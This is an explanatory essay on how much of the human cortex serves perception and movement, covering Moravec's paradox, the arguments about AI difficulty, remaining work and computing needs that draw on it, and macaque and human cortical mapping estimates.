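# How much of the human brain serves perception and movement, and what that says about the difficulty of artificial intelligence

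## What the claim says, and the parts of the brain it concerns

A common claim about the human brain holds that most of its tissue deals with input from the senses and with control of the body, and that abstract thought, such as mathematics or long-range planning, takes up a small remainder. This is the allocation claim, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, has drawn conclusions about AI from it. People who forecast AI care about it because many of them use the brain as a yardstick for the computing that intelligence needs, and if most of the brain is there to see and to move, then a machine that only handles text might need far less than a brain's worth, as one commenter pointed out under the forum post *Are big brains for processing sensory input?*

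"Most of the brain" can mean most of its area, its cells or its activity. A region can also deal with the senses by receiving their signals directly, or only after they have passed through several other regions. Whether the claim is true depends on which of these the speaker means, and telling them apart requires some anatomy.

### The main parts

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends brief electrical pulses down its own fibre. A synapse is the connection through which one neuron's pulses affect another. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, uses round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or about a thousand synapses per neuron.

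The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Almost all of it is neocortex, a six-layered tissue that only mammals have. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* (Stepien, Vaid and Huttner, 2021) gives its area in humans as 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres, roughly a square 40 to 45 centimetres on a side, and its average thickness as 2.6 millimetres. The white matter under the cortex consists of bundled fibres that connect the parts of the cortex with one another and with the rest of the brain. The cortex and white matter together make up about 80% of the brain's mass but contain only about a fifth of its neurons.

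The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, makes up only 10 to 15% of brain mass across mammals (Hofman, 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*), but it holds most of the neurons. Anatomists long thought it served only movement.

Deep inside the brain, the thalamus relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons near the thalamus, help select which action goes ahead. In *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems*, Dean, Fan and colleagues (2019) write that the cerebellum then times the selected movement precisely and coordinates it, and that in humans it also supports some cognitive skills, including reading. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, and its own circuits maintain breathing and heartbeat and drive many eye movements.

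### Primary areas and association cortex

Anatomists divide the cortex into areas. A primary area either receives a sense's main input through the thalamus or sends out the main commands for movement. The primary visual area is at the very back of the head, the primary auditory area is in the temporal lobe at the side, and the primary touch area is in a strip that runs down from the top of the head. The primary motor area is in a parallel strip just in front of the touch area.

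Textbooks call the rest of the cortex association cortex, and Macmillan's *Cognition and the Association Cortex* says that it produces cognition. This description can mislead, because association cortex includes two kinds of tissue. Unimodal association cortex processes signals from a single sense, at a later stage than the primary area. Heteromodal association cortex combines signals from several senses or is not tied to any particular one. Mesulam's *From sensation to cognition* (1998) orders the cortex from primary through unimodal to heteromodal zones, and then to the limbic zones, which are involved in emotion and memory. The neuroscientists Binder and Desai locate large regions not tied to any one sense in the lower part of the parietal lobe (the upper rear of the cortex) and in much of the temporal lobe, where several streams of perceptual processing meet.

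The allocation claim depends heavily on whether unimodal association cortex counts as "sensory" or as "thought". Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the claim because they classify this tissue differently.

### Seeing a cup and reaching for it

Suppose someone at a desk notices a cup and picks it up. Light from the cup falls on the retina, and fibres carry the signal to the thalamus, which passes it to the primary visual area. The signal arrives mainly in the fourth of the cortex's six layers, which lecture notes from Le Moyne College identify as the entry point for sensory data. Neighbouring points in this area respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so the cup's outline activates a distorted outline on the cortex. This arrangement is called a topological map. Other maps represent the skin, the body's muscles and the range of sound frequencies. The brainstem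 also has a map of eye and neck movements, which helps the eyes jump to the cup.

The signal spreads from the primary area to many further visual areas. *Notes on Cortical Areas in Mammals* (Sereno, 1996), an unpublished but detailed survey, describes how these areas divide in monkeys. Areas towards the parietal lobe mostly receive information about motion, location and depth, which is needed for reaching. Areas along the underside of the temporal lobe mostly receive information about colour, shape and shading, which helps to tell a cup from a bowl. All of these visual areas are association cortex by the textbook definition.

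The brain has to combine sight, sound, touch and words to know that the object is a cup, that it will clink when it touches the saucer, and that it probably holds cold coffee. It uses heteromodal cortex to combine them. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds the intention to drink. It and the basal ganglia, connected by loops through the thalamus, select reaching for the cup over, say, continuing to type. The premotor cortex prepares the movement, and the primary motor area sends commands from its fifth layer through the brainstem to the spinal cord. The cerebellum adjusts the timing as the arm moves. When the fingers meet the handle, signals from the skin travel through the thalamus to the primary area for touch, and the grip tightens.

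One more area is involved as the cup approaches the mouth. In monkeys, Colby and colleagues recorded from a region only a few millimetres wide, on the border between visual and touch cortex, where a neuron that responds to a touch on the mouth also responds to the sight of something heading for the mouth. Sereno emphasizes this finding because the region combines two senses and lies in a part of the brain that textbooks describe as abstract, yet it contains a fairly concrete map of the face.

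Processing in the brain is less orderly than this sequence suggests. Mesulam stresses that connections between zones run both ways, so later stages influence earlier ones. The review *How Senses Work Together* reports that even primary areas show some effect of the other senses. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a recent clinical review, describes the passage from sensory to association cortex as a gradient, with vision and bodily movement at one end and no sharp boundary. Any percentage reported for "sensory cortex" therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn.

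### How researchers assign a function to a place

Nineteenth-century physicians started from nearly the opposite of the allocation claim. Paul Broca linked speech production to one part of the cortex in 1861. According to Sereno, Broca believed that the cortex served only higher mental functions and that the brainstem and spinal cord handled sensation and movement.

Broca drew his evidence from brain damage. If a patient loses an ability after an injury in one place, the ability depended on that place or on fibres that ran through it. Early in the twentieth century, Gordon Holmes mapped the human primary visual area by studying patients with wounds at the back of the head. But damage does not show what a region did while it was healthy, or whether it worked alone. It is also least informative about cortex tied to no single sense, which is where the allocation claim most needs evidence. *Echoes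 of the Brain*, a study of such cortex, defines it partly by the varied, non-specific symptoms that follow injury to it.

In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied electric current to the exposed cortex of animals and made particular muscles move. This revealed a map of the body in tissue that most of their contemporaries believed served only the mind. A movement produced this way shows that activity at the stimulated point can cause it, but the absence of a response shows much less about what an area does. Large parts of the human cortex produce neither movement nor sensation when a surgeon stimulates them, and they might serve thought, a late stage of perception, or any other function that a pulse of current fails to reproduce.

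From the late 1950s, researchers could use fine electrodes to record from one neuron or a few at a time. No other method is as precise, but it requires surgery, so most of the results come from animals. Dean and colleagues point out that even modern versions record from only tens to thousands of neurons at once. Many of the best maps come from anaesthetised monkeys. Neurons in an unconscious monkey's visual cortex still respond to light, but the monkey is not planning anything, so we cannot learn from these recordings whether the same neurons take part in planning. Similarly, Sereno says that researchers learned about the structure of the cortex from the body maps they recorded in the 1930s, but almost nothing about what each area does.

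Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can be used on healthy people who are awake. It detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity indirectly and with a delay. Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, used it to map vision, hearing and movement in the same volunteers. The volunteers watched a wedge rotate around the centre of gaze, listened to sounds that swept up or down in frequency, and moved parts of the body in order from face to foot and back. A continuous patch of cortex counted as a topological map if its signal rose and fell in step with the cycle of stimuli or movements and different points in it peaked at different times.

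Most of those scans divided the brain into cubes 3.2 millimetres on a side. A patch of cortex that wide contains around a million neurons, by Stepien and colleagues' figures, so two intermingled populations with different jobs can look like one. Averaging across people blurs small areas further, since their position varies from brain to brain. A region active during a task also may not be necessary for it, so fMRI results are more convincing when evidence from brain damage agrees with them.

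Tracing studies map the connections between brain areas. A researcher injects a dye into one spot in an animal's brain, the fibres transport it, and a microscope shows where it ended up. This reveals which areas can influence one another, but not what information the signals carry. Sereno also points out that many studies reporting a convergence of the senses compared an injection in one animal with an injection in another, although the borders of areas differ between animals. When Barnes and Pandya put three distinguishable tracers into a single hemisphere in 1992, they found only small places where the senses overlapped, and most of the labelled cells there were linked to a single sense. The nearest equivalent in living people is a form of MRI that shows only the large bundles of fibres.

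Because each method has gaps, researchers prefer to define an area by several criteria at once. Sereno lists the area's appearance under the microscope, its connections, its map and the responses of its neurons. Appearance alone has proved unreliable. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 chart is still in use, missed an area for visual motion that researchers later found in all primates. In 1946 Karl Lashley and George Clark independently divided up the same monkey brain sections and got very different results. The human cortex is harder to map, and Van Essen and Glasser describe how the current map, drawn from MRI, builds on invasive work in mice and monkeys.

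### Four readings of the claim

The narrowest reading of the claim is that the primary areas alone make up most of the cortex. This is true if the primary areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement, together with the small ones for smell and taste, cover more than half of the cortex's surface. This reading is the easiest to check because primary areas have the clearest borders. But the measurements have to come from human brains, because the primary visual area takes up a smaller share of the cortex in apes than in monkeys, and a smaller share still in humans.

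A looser reading of the claim counts every area organised by a sense or a part of the body, including unimodal association cortex as well as the primary areas. Sereno asserted this version outright for monkeys in 1996. It is true for humans if such areas cover more than half of the cortex, but the total depends on the criterion for including an area. The most advanced visual areas count if an area need only respond mainly to one sense, but not if it must contain a topological map, because their maps fade.

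Researchers also disagree about what fills the large part of human cortex outside the primary areas. Sereno suggested that it is mostly enlarged versions of areas that monkeys have, in which case the reading would carry over from monkeys to people. Hofman takes the growth of association cortex as a sign that relatively more of the human brain serves conceptual processing, in which case it might not. The allocation claim also says that little tissue serves abstract thought. Even if sense-bound areas do cover most of the human cortex, this follows only if an area organised by a sense takes no part in such thought. Sereno and colleagues report that this intuition is widespread among people who study cognition with brain scanners, but do not share it themselves.

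The claim can also mean that most of the brain's neurons serve sensation and movement. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, so this reading depends mainly on the cerebellum, and is true if the great bulk of it serves those functions. The share of cortical area used for the senses matters little, because the cortex has only a fifth of the brain's neurons, which would not be a majority even if all of them served the senses.

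The claim may instead mean that most of the brain's work from moment to moment is sensing and moving. Estimates of computing power require this version. A report from Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI research, describes a method that starts with a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate and scales up to the whole, which requires knowing how much of the brain's work that part does. Work could be measured in energy, pulses or events at synapses. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the whole brain the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. By that measure, this version of the claim is true if more than half of the operations serve perception and movement. A map of the cortex cannot settle the question, because a large area may be less active than a small one, and because the same circuit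 might help to steer a hand at one moment and to imagine steering it at the next. If circuits are shared in this way, one would have to divide the work by what each circuit is doing at the time, as well as by its location.

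## How the claim became an argument about AI

Moravec came to the allocation claim through robotics. In the early 1970s he was a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and was trying to make a computer perceive depth from pairs of images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his mainframe was far too weak to do even this in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system.

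Early AI programs did much better at tasks that educated adults find hard than at seeing and handling objects. James Slagle's 1961 program solved calculus problems at the level of college students and got an A on an MIT exam, according to Marvin Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). Other programs proved theorems and played good checkers. Then research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes the result as a shock. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

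Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, explains why early robots took so long to process what their cameras recorded. A good camera picture reaches the computer as about a million numbers, each giving the shade of one point, and nothing in the list marks where a teacup ends and the table begins. The first programs avoided the problem by working only with bright blocks on a dark tabletop. Shakey, a mobile robot built around 1970 at the research institute SRI, needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The Stanford Cart, which Moravec worked on, moved a metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each step, so crossing a large room took five hours. At the end of the 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but robots for picking up the pieces were still complex and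 unreliable.

This contrast is called Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has since objected that the paradox describes what the AI community found worth working on, and he may be partly right. Moravec's own history gives this some support. He reports that Shakey's designers cared mostly about logical planning and left vision largely to staff engineers and undergraduates. But the Cart project put perception first from the start, and the Cart was still very slow.

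### Moravec's explanation

Moravec connected the paradox with the brain well before he wrote his best-known passage about it. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that large portions of the nervous system serve the skills computers were worst at, and that computers would probably not match people until they could process as much data as those portions do. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow.

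By 1984 he had added an argument based on how old each ability is. Evolution, he argued, had been developing the senses and muscle control for a billion years, and common sense for perhaps a million. He called deep thinking a "parlor trick" a few thousand years old, which a few people learn against their natures. He concluded that computers could compete with people at intellectual work because people do it so inefficiently.

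The passage that later writers quote is from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that the "large, highly evolved sensory and motor portions" of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. He called reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. He described abstract thought as a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which people have not yet mastered. He thought it was not very difficult in itself and only seemed so when people did it.

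In 1991 he wrote that AI had imitated some aspects of rational thought, but that this seemed to be "only about one millionth of the problem". He did not explain how he arrived at this figure, but it matches a comparison earlier in the essay. He had estimated that an average computer of the time was about equal to a person in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

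The millionth is therefore best read as a ratio of computing power, which Moravec had extrapolated from the retina. It cannot be a ratio of tissue. If sensory and motor tissue took up nine tenths of the brain and reasoning one tenth, the difference in size would account for only a factor of nine. The sensory and motor tissue, which is older, would also have to be about 110,000 times as efficient.

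### What Minsky and Brooks added

Minsky noticed the same contrast but explained it without referring to brain tissue. Slagle's finished program needed only about a hundred facts. Most were simple rules of algebra, and some helped it estimate which of two problems would be easier. A child who builds a toy house out of blocks has to combine knowledge of shape, space, balance, strain and much else. Minsky argued that expert knowledge can be narrow and quite simple, even if it was hard to discover. Galileo saw the need for calculus but did not manage to invent it, and any good student can now learn it.

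Minsky had learned this partly from a robot that he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to build in the late 1960s. It was meant to play with blocks, using a mechanical hand and a television camera. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), lists the programs this took. Some found the edges of the blocks, some recognised the hand, some used touch to check for errors in the camera's view, and others planned and confirmed that each planned step had happened. One seemingly simple planning problem was how to stop the robot from reusing blocks that were already part of its tower. Minsky therefore found it hard to build a good deal of ordinary thought, of a kind not usually attributed to the visual or motor cortex.

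Minsky also explained why the difficulty came as a surprise. People are least aware of what their minds do best, and they notice a mental process mainly when it fails. He concluded that we cannot trust our offhand judgements about which of our abilities are simple.

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks looked back at Shakey, the Cart and a French robot called Hilare. All three could use the most powerful computers available and worked in surroundings that researchers had simplified for them. They still spent much of their processing time on perception and on building an internal model of the room, and relatively little on planning and acting. This is more direct evidence than anatomy can give that perception needs more computation than planning, but it comes from only one approach to robot design. Brooks thought a complete internal model was unnecessary,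 and he built robots that reacted directly to a changing world without one.

### The difficulty argument

Put together, these ideas give the difficulty argument, which in its usual form has three premises:

1. Most of the brain's tissue serves perception and movement.
2. The amount of tissue that serves a function reflects the amount of computation that the function needs.
3. Evolution has optimised older functions better than newer ones, and perception and movement are far older than reasoning.
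4. Therefore reasoning is easier to build than perception and movement.

Readers seem to have added the word "most". In the works discussed here, Moravec writes of "large" portions, parts or fractions, and in both 1978 and 1984 he put the visual system at about a tenth of the brain. That is a lot for one sense, but hearing, touch and movement would have to account for another four tenths to bring the total to half. He also did not always separate perception from reasoning. In 1978 he listed the skills that use large portions of the nervous system as "seeing, hearing, language and common sense reasoning". If language and common sense are included, the claim contrasts everyday abilities with specialised ones such as chess and calculus, and it no longer matches the anatomist's division between sensory areas and the rest.

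Moravec believes that the amount of brain tissue devoted to a function reflects how much computation it requires, but only for evolutionarily old functions, and he acknowledges the guesswork in his estimates. In 1984 he assumed that the visual cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the extension from the retina to the whole brain a "risky extrapolation".

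For newer skills he believed nearly the reverse. When a person does arithmetic, he wrote in 2000, tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems work to process about one digit a second. Yet by his 1984 calculation, a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, or about a thousand cells, could add a thousand numbers a second if rewired as an adding circuit. So a task can occupy an enormous amount of tissue but need very little computation. The amount of tissue is therefore not always a good guide to how hard a skill is to build, since arithmetic was the first thing that computers did well.

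Moravec himself held that evolution has had more time to optimise older skills, which explains why arithmetic is an exception. Brooks doubted that evolution optimises so well. He wrote that it patches together systems that already work to meet the latest pressure, so its solutions to much of intelligence may be "terribly suboptimal". A common paraphrase of Moravec omits brain tissue and makes the difficulty of copying a skill proportional to how long the skill has been evolving.

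The argument also depends on a usually unstated assumption that whatever needs more computation is harder to build. Moravec saw the two as closely linked because he blamed AI's slow progress mainly on weak computers. McCarthy disagreed from the start. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a response to an early paper of Moravec's, he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the power Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On McCarthy's view, a function might need very little computation and still be extremely hard to build because nobody has worked out how it is done.

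### The remainder, discount and dependence arguments

The difficulty argument is about which abilities are hard. The allocation claim also appears in arguments about how much of AI is left to do, how much computing it will take, and whether one can build a reasoning machine separately at all. The remainder argument concerns what is left:

1. Most of the cortex serves perception and movement.
2. AI systems can now do what those regions do.
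3. The rest of the cortex is no harder to match, area for area.
4. Therefore AI is nearly complete.

Moravec came close to this argument in 1991, in a forecast for the 2030s. He observed that reasoning programs work only from small amounts of clear and correct information, and that a camera's output is too large and too noisy for them. He expected that by the 2030s robots would have human-like perception and movement, and software that simulated their surroundings. The simulation would contain clear facts, for example that a knife is on the countertop. The robot could then be "married to a reasoning program" to produce a machine with most human abilities. He thought this last step would be easy because conventional AI would have perfected reasoning in the meantime. But he was counting abilities rather than regions of cortex. Brooks was sceptical of robots that joined symbolic reasoning to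 a reactive body in this way. He thought they performed a little better but only postponed the point at which the reasoning part reached its limits.

The discount argument concerns computing power:

1. The whole brain performs a certain amount of computation.
2. Most of that computation serves perception and movement.
3. A reasoning machine can leave that part out.
4. Therefore a reasoning machine needs much less computing than a whole brain.

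The forum commenter's remark about text-only machines was an argument of this kind. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* made a similar point about a narrower kind of thought. It compared calculation and other procedural thinking to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which show only when the pool is calm. People calm it imperfectly, by concentrating hard. Moravec argued that because "ripples are safer in a shallow pan", getting rid of the pool is much easier than calming it.

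Moravec did not extend this to intelligence in general. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson about computing power and progress in AI, he accused McCarthy and others of a "giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious part of thought. He argued that most intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

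That objection is a form of the dependence argument:

1. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a great deal of knowledge about the world.
2. Human reasoning works only because it can draw on that knowledge.
3. A machine cannot get the knowledge, or a good enough substitute, in any other way.
4. Therefore nobody can build a reasoning machine without first building perception and movement.

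Moravec states the first two premises in *Mind Children* and adds that a beginner can manage a task by conscious thought alone, but a master draws on the hidden resources of the older areas of the brain. He was less definite about other ways of getting the knowledge. In 1984 he called building upwards from mobile robots the "surest bet", but said the traditional approach might also succeed as computers grew. In 1991 he mentioned Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, whose staff expected to need over a hundred million sentences. He doubted that existing computers could cope with so many facts, because each new one can interact with all the others. His doubt was about the computers of 1991, so it leaves open whether the knowledge has to come through a body.

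### Opposite conclusions from the same passage

The discount and dependence arguments can start from the same map of the brain and lead to opposite advice. An engineer persuaded by the first may leave out the sensory and motor parts to save computing, while one persuaded by the second may build them first because everything else depends on them.

The passage in *Mind Children* contains both the dependence argument and the difficulty argument. Moravec says that reasoning is effective only because sensory and motor knowledge supports it, but also that abstract thought is a new trick and not very difficult in itself. These claims seem to conflict, since something that requires the whole sensory and motor system can hardly be easier to build than that system.

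The two claims are consistent if "reasoning" means something different in each. In the claim that reasoning is easy, it means following a procedure, such as working through an integral or a chess position, which 1970s programs could do without any support. In the claim that reasoning depends on such support, it means sound judgement about the world. Moravec's 1991 example is a medical program that may prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. So a program that reasons like a college freshman in algebra is evidence that the procedure is easy to automate, but little evidence of how hard judgement will be.

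In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Moravec's passage against what she calls the fallacy that easy things are easy and hard things are hard. One of her examples is the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognise one's mother. Another is the researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. She thinks both of them badly underestimated unconscious perception and thought. She takes from Moravec the point that people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is, and so expect AI too soon.

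Mitchell's quotation stops just before Moravec calls abstract thought a new trick and not intrinsically difficult. The quoted part supports only the claim that AI is harder than it looks, so a reader would not learn that Moravec also thought part of it was easier. Mitchell's reading is closer to Minsky's than to the difficulty argument because it depends on what people fail to notice about their own minds. It would hold even if sensory and motor tissue were a small part of the brain. She also calls it a fallacy to assume that intelligence can exist apart from a body, which puts her closer to dependence than to the discount. Her mid-2021 list of the hardest tasks for machines includes carrying on a conversation, an item that has dated quickly.

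### The premise each argument needs most

The argument about difficulty depends more on the premise about optimisation than on the claim about how much of the brain serves perception and movement. Without a large difference in efficiency, the brain's proportions give a ratio of perhaps nine to one, far below Moravec's million to one, and arithmetic becomes a counterexample.

The remainder argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unmatched cortex is no harder to match than the rest. A small region could hold the one function that nobody knows how to build, in which case a system that matched nine tenths of the cortex might be no closer to completion than one that matched half.

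The discount argument works only if a machine can reason well without the parts it leaves out, and without replacing them with something that needs as much computation. It also depends more than the other arguments on the exact figures. Leaving out perception and movement would cut the computation needed to a fifth if they account for four fifths of the brain's computation, but only to half if they account for half.

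The dependence argument holds only if the knowledge has no other source. The amount of brain tissue matters least here, since reasoning could depend completely on a sensory system that took up a twentieth of the brain. If a machine can get enough of the same knowledge from written text, it can do without a body, even if human thought never could.

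## How much of the cortex is sensory or motor

The parts of the cortex that serve the senses and movement make up about three quarters of its surface area in macaque monkeys and about half in humans. The primary sensory and motor areas alone cover less than a quarter of the human cortex. People often apply the macaque figure to humans, so it helps to know which species a percentage came from and what the researchers counted as sensory.

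Researchers usually measure the cortex by surface area because it is a sheet. They reconstruct the sheet from slices or scans, draw borders between its regions, and add up the regions' areas.

### The macaque map

*Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, published by Felleman and Van Essen in 1991, included a map of one macaque hemisphere that became a standard reference. They traced the cortex through slices two millimetres apart, laid it out flat, and marked the borders of the areas then known. They counted an area as visual if its neurons responded to visual stimuli or if it received major inputs from areas already known to be visual. They found 32 such areas and judged 25 of them to be mainly or entirely visual. They called the other seven visual-association areas, which received extensive visual input but had looser ties to vision.

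The 32 visual areas covered 55% of the neocortex. Areas for touch and body position covered 11%, motor areas 8% and auditory areas 3%, for a total of about 77%. Most of the rest was in the prefrontal cortex, the cingulate region on the inner wall of the hemisphere, and unclassified tissue.

One of the seven visual-association areas, area 46, is in the prefrontal cortex, and two others are in a strip of the temporal lobe that responds to several senses. Without all seven, vision falls to about 47% of the neocortex, and the total for the senses and movement falls to about 70%. The allocation claim is true of this monkey's cortex whether or not these areas are included.

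The figures for single areas are much less reliable. Felleman and Van Essen had to copy most of the borders from studies of other animals, and they thought this introduced errors of 50% or more for some areas. Sharply defined areas such as the primary visual area also vary about twofold in size from one macaque to another. They advised readers to trust the size of any one area only to within a factor of two. The total for vision should be more accurate, because misplacing a border between two visual areas doesn't change their combined size.

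Van Essen (2003), in *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, later repeated the exercise on an MRI reconstruction of another macaque. He assigned 52% of the whole cortex to vision, 10% to touch and body position, 8% to movement, 3% to hearing and 1% to smell. He left 25% unassigned and described it as mostly cognitive or emotional in function. He took the boundaries between the senses from the 1991 analysis, so the close agreement with the earlier figures is not independent confirmation.

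### Human estimates, sense by sense

The same chapter contains an estimate for humans. Van Essen mapped the results of many published brain-imaging studies onto one person's right hemisphere, which had a surface of 950 square centimetres. Cortex that was mainly visual covered about 27% of the hemisphere. Hearing took up about 8%, touch and body position 7%, and movement 7%. These add up to 49%, and Van Essen assigned the remaining 51% to cognition, emotion and language.

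He called these assignments provisional, and the visual figure could be too high or too low. The region he treated as visual includes a large part of the parietal lobe that becomes active when people shift their attention or gaze. Someone who regards the control of attention as a kind of thought would count some of this tissue as cognitive instead of visual.

On the other hand, the 27% for visual cortex may be too low. Van Essen stretched the macaque map over the human one, using landmarks that probably correspond in the two species. The macaque areas that help to recognise objects fell well in front of the human regions known to respond to visual stimuli. Human visual cortex may reach further forward in the temporal lobe than researchers had realised, which would raise the 27%. Alternatively, the human versions of these areas may lie within the known visual region, which would leave the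 figure unchanged. Either this correction or the previous one could move the total by more than the single percentage point that separates it from half.

### Counting topological maps

In 2022, Sereno and colleagues used a stricter test, counting cortex as sensory or motor only if they could find a topological map in it. They relied on their own scans instead of combining other people's studies.

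Each volunteer had four scans per sense, each lasting about eight and a half minutes. Two ran in reverse, because the delay in the fMRI signal differs between regions, and averaging the two directions cancels these differences. The researchers then averaged the results across volunteers on a standard model of the cortical surface. They drew borders by hand around connected patches that each represented most of the visual field on one side, the range of sound frequencies, or the body.

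Sereno and colleagues found 117 regions in each hemisphere, of which 57 were visual, 34 auditory, 20 somatosensory (for touch and body position) and 6 motor. Together they covered 47% of the neocortex. The count is higher than the number of areas as usually defined, because the researchers split some large areas into parts. For example, they counted the primary motor area as three regions, for the face, hand and foot.

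Five of the visual regions and seven of the auditory ones were in the frontal lobe. A few of these were in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers usually associate with planning and holding information in mind. The non-sensory half of the cortex is therefore not simply the front half.

A map is good evidence that activity in a patch of cortex depends in an orderly way on where something appears, how high a sound is, or which part of the body moves, but the patch may also do other things. Sereno and colleagues also gave people three harder tasks: imagining a route through familiar places, reading short paragraphs, and following a story told in pictures. After they subtracted the activity produced by a simpler version of each task, well over half of the remaining activity was in visual and auditory regions with maps.

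Sereno and colleagues acknowledge that simple mapping experiments cannot separate sensory responses from the effects of attention, although more elaborate ones can. People tend to attend to the rotating wedge in the vision scans, so a patch of cortex whose activity follows the wedge may reflect the viewer's attention. If some of the frontal maps are maps of attention, counting them as sensory cortex assumes that directing attention is part of perception.

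The absence of a map is even harder to interpret. In owl monkeys, a complete map of a quarter of the visual field can be barely more than a millimetre wide, smaller than one of the cubes in the human scans. Maps in some areas also shift when the eyes move, and Sereno and colleagues suggest that imperfect control of this shifting could make higher areas look messier than they are. Their experiments also left out some parts of the body, and the map of the body surface had a gap between the hand and the foot, where the genitals and breathing muscles are probably represented.

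An area can also serve a single sense without a detectable map. In the macaque, Felleman and Van Essen found measurable maps in only about half of the areas they identified as visual. More than 47% of human cortex may therefore serve the senses, and the share that serves only the senses may differ from 47%.

The share of the human cortex that counts as sensory or motor depends on how its areas are labelled. A well-known map that Glasser and colleagues published in 2016 divides each hemisphere into 180 areas, using several kinds of evidence, including the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Calculating a percentage from this map requires deciding which areas are sensory or motor.

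In 2011, Yeo and colleagues grouped patches of cortex whose activity rises and falls together while people rest in a scanner, which gave seven large networks. One is visual, and another covers bodily sensation and movement. The frontal eye fields, which help direct the gaze, have a visual map in Sereno and colleagues' 2022 study but belong to an attention network in Yeo and colleagues' scheme. Adding up only the visual and bodily networks would therefore leave out tissue that Sereno and colleagues include.

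### The share under three boundaries

The table gives the share of the human cortex under three definitions of sensory and motor tissue.

| What counts as sensory or motor | Share of human cortex | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Primary areas only | More than 2% and less than about 24% | Limits calculated from Van Essen's estimates |
| Primary areas and association areas tied to one sense or to movement | About 49% | Sum of Van Essen's estimates for vision, hearing, touch and movement |
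| Every area with a topological map | About 47% | Measured by Sereno and colleagues |

The first row is a range because Van Essen gives a separate figure for only one primary area, the visual one, which covers 2.2% of the human hemisphere. Adding all of the cortex for hearing, touch and movement gives an upper limit of about 24%. The true share must be well below this, because the total for hearing includes many later areas. Only three of the 34 auditory regions in Sereno and colleagues' list belong to the core that receives the main input. The primary areas for smell and taste would add little, since all the cortex for these two senses comes to less than 2% in the macaque. The narrowest reading of the allocation claim is therefore far from true for humans.

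The figures in the second and third rows are close, although they rest on different tests. Van Essen counted any area that seemed to serve mainly one sense, with or without a map. Sereno and colleagues counted any area with a map, including several that combine vision and touch. Including every area that passes either test would give at least the larger figure, and probably slightly more than half of the cortex, while requiring both would give less than half. Neither estimate is precise enough to settle whether "most" is correct for humans, because the answer depends on a few percentage points.

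Changing the boundaries can affect the estimate for a single sense even more. In *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment*, Ikeda, Autio and colleagues (2022) identified auditory cortex in macaques by its high myelin content and found that it covered 0.6% of the cortex. Felleman and Van Essen's figure for the auditory areas of the same species was more than five times as large. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the two groups included different sets of areas.

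The share also depends on whether it is measured by surface area, volume or number of neurons. The human cortex is thicker in association areas such as the prefrontal cortex than in primary areas, according to Stepien and colleagues, so sensory and motor cortex makes up a smaller share by volume than by surface area. Ikeda and colleagues found a similar difference in night monkeys, in which the primary visual area takes up 18.8% of the cortical surface but only 15.3% of its volume. Counting neurons can instead raise the share, because neurons are packed more densely in the primary visual area.

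### Why macaque figures overstate the human share

The human hemisphere that Van Essen studied had about nine times the surface area of the macaque hemisphere mapped in 1991. Most of the additional cortex is outside the sensory and motor areas, so those areas make up a smaller share of the cortex in humans than in macaques.

The primary visual area grew much less than the rest of the cortex. It covers about 21 square centimetres in Van Essen's human hemisphere and about 11 in the 1991 macaque, so it is less than twice as large, while the whole cortex is nine times as large. All the visual areas together are nearly five times as large in the human, and the cortex that Van Essen did not assign to any sense or to movement is roughly 18 times as large. The human brain therefore has much more visual cortex than the macaque's, and vision takes up a smaller share only because other areas expanded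 faster.

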